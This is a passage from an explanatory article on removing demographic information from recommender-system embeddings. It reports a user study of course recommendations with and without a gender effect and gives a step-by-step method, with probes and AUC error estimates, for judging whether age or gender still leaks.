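Purity is the correlation between how far each course moved in a group's ranking and how strongly the other group preferred it. A value near 1 means the changes closely followed the differences between men's and women's preferences. Removing the direction gave a purity of only 0.35, so many of the changes had little to do with those differences. Krause and colleagues devised both this measure and the method that scored best on it, and they tested only one small data set.

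The user study included responses from 378 women and 384 men in its analysis. Each participant made ten choices among the first 50 courses and then got recommendations from the other 50. Half of the participants got them from the standard recommender and half from the version without the gender effect. Half of each group first read a short explanation of gender bias, including a statement that the system had removed it, whether or not this was true.

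Overall, participants rated the standard recommendations significantly higher for both quality and satisfaction. The difference came from the women; men slightly preferred the recommendations without the gender effect, but not significantly. The explanation made no significant difference.

These results show that removing a gender effect can lower satisfaction for one group and not for another, but not whether women prefer recommendations with the gender effect because they are women or because they were the majority in the training data. The recommender was trained on almost three times as many women as men, so it may have had more information about women's tastes to lose.

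The study also measured what people said about courses, not which ones they went on to take. Satisfaction matters more for films than for education, where a service may accept lower ratings to offer men and women the same opportunities. The tested method changed the scores rather than the embeddings, so the results don't show how users would react to an eraser such as LEACE.

### How to evaluate a removal method

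The film analyst can combine these tests to find out what a removal method achieves on her own data:

1. **Set some users aside before any training.** She should fit both the recommender and the removal method without them, then compute their embeddings from their viewing histories. If her recommender has to store an embedding for each user, she can include their choices in training but withhold their ages from the removal method.
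2. **Train several probes on the finished embeddings.** These should include a linear probe, a neural network and a tree-based classifier such as XGBoost. She should split the set-aside users into one group for training the probes and another for testing them, and report the highest score. She should also run the probes on the original embeddings, because a probe that can't find age there proves nothing when it fails after removal.
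3. **Compare the recommendation lists.** She can predict age from each list with both the demographic ratio and a trained classifier. Running the same tests on random and most-popular recommendations shows how much of the difference comes from leaving out films that people have already seen.
4. **Measure accuracy separately for each group.** An overall NDCG can hide a large loss for a small group. She should also check people whose tastes are unusual for their age, since a method that replaces one stereotype with another may harm them most.
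5. **Repeat everything with several random starts and several strengths of removal.** She should look at the individual runs as well as the average.

She also needs enough test users to tell a small leak from chance. If a probe has learned nothing, and the test includes m people from one group and n from the other, the standard error of its AUC is about

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

If she tested on a fifth of MovieLens-1M, she would have about 342 women and 866 men, and the AUC would have a standard error of 0.018. With no leak, 95% of tests would give an AUC between about 0.46 and 0.54. A score of 0.53 would therefore be compatible with no leak, but the 0.6 that remained in the study by Vassøy and colleagues would be clear evidence of one.

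The version she should choose depends on her goal. If she wants only similar lists across ages, she can take the most accurate version whose lists reveal no more about age than the neutral baselines do. If she wants to allow differences that taste explains, she can run the tests among users with the same preference, as in a conditional audit. For privacy, she needs a version that passes the tests on both the embeddings and the lists, even if its recommendations are worse.
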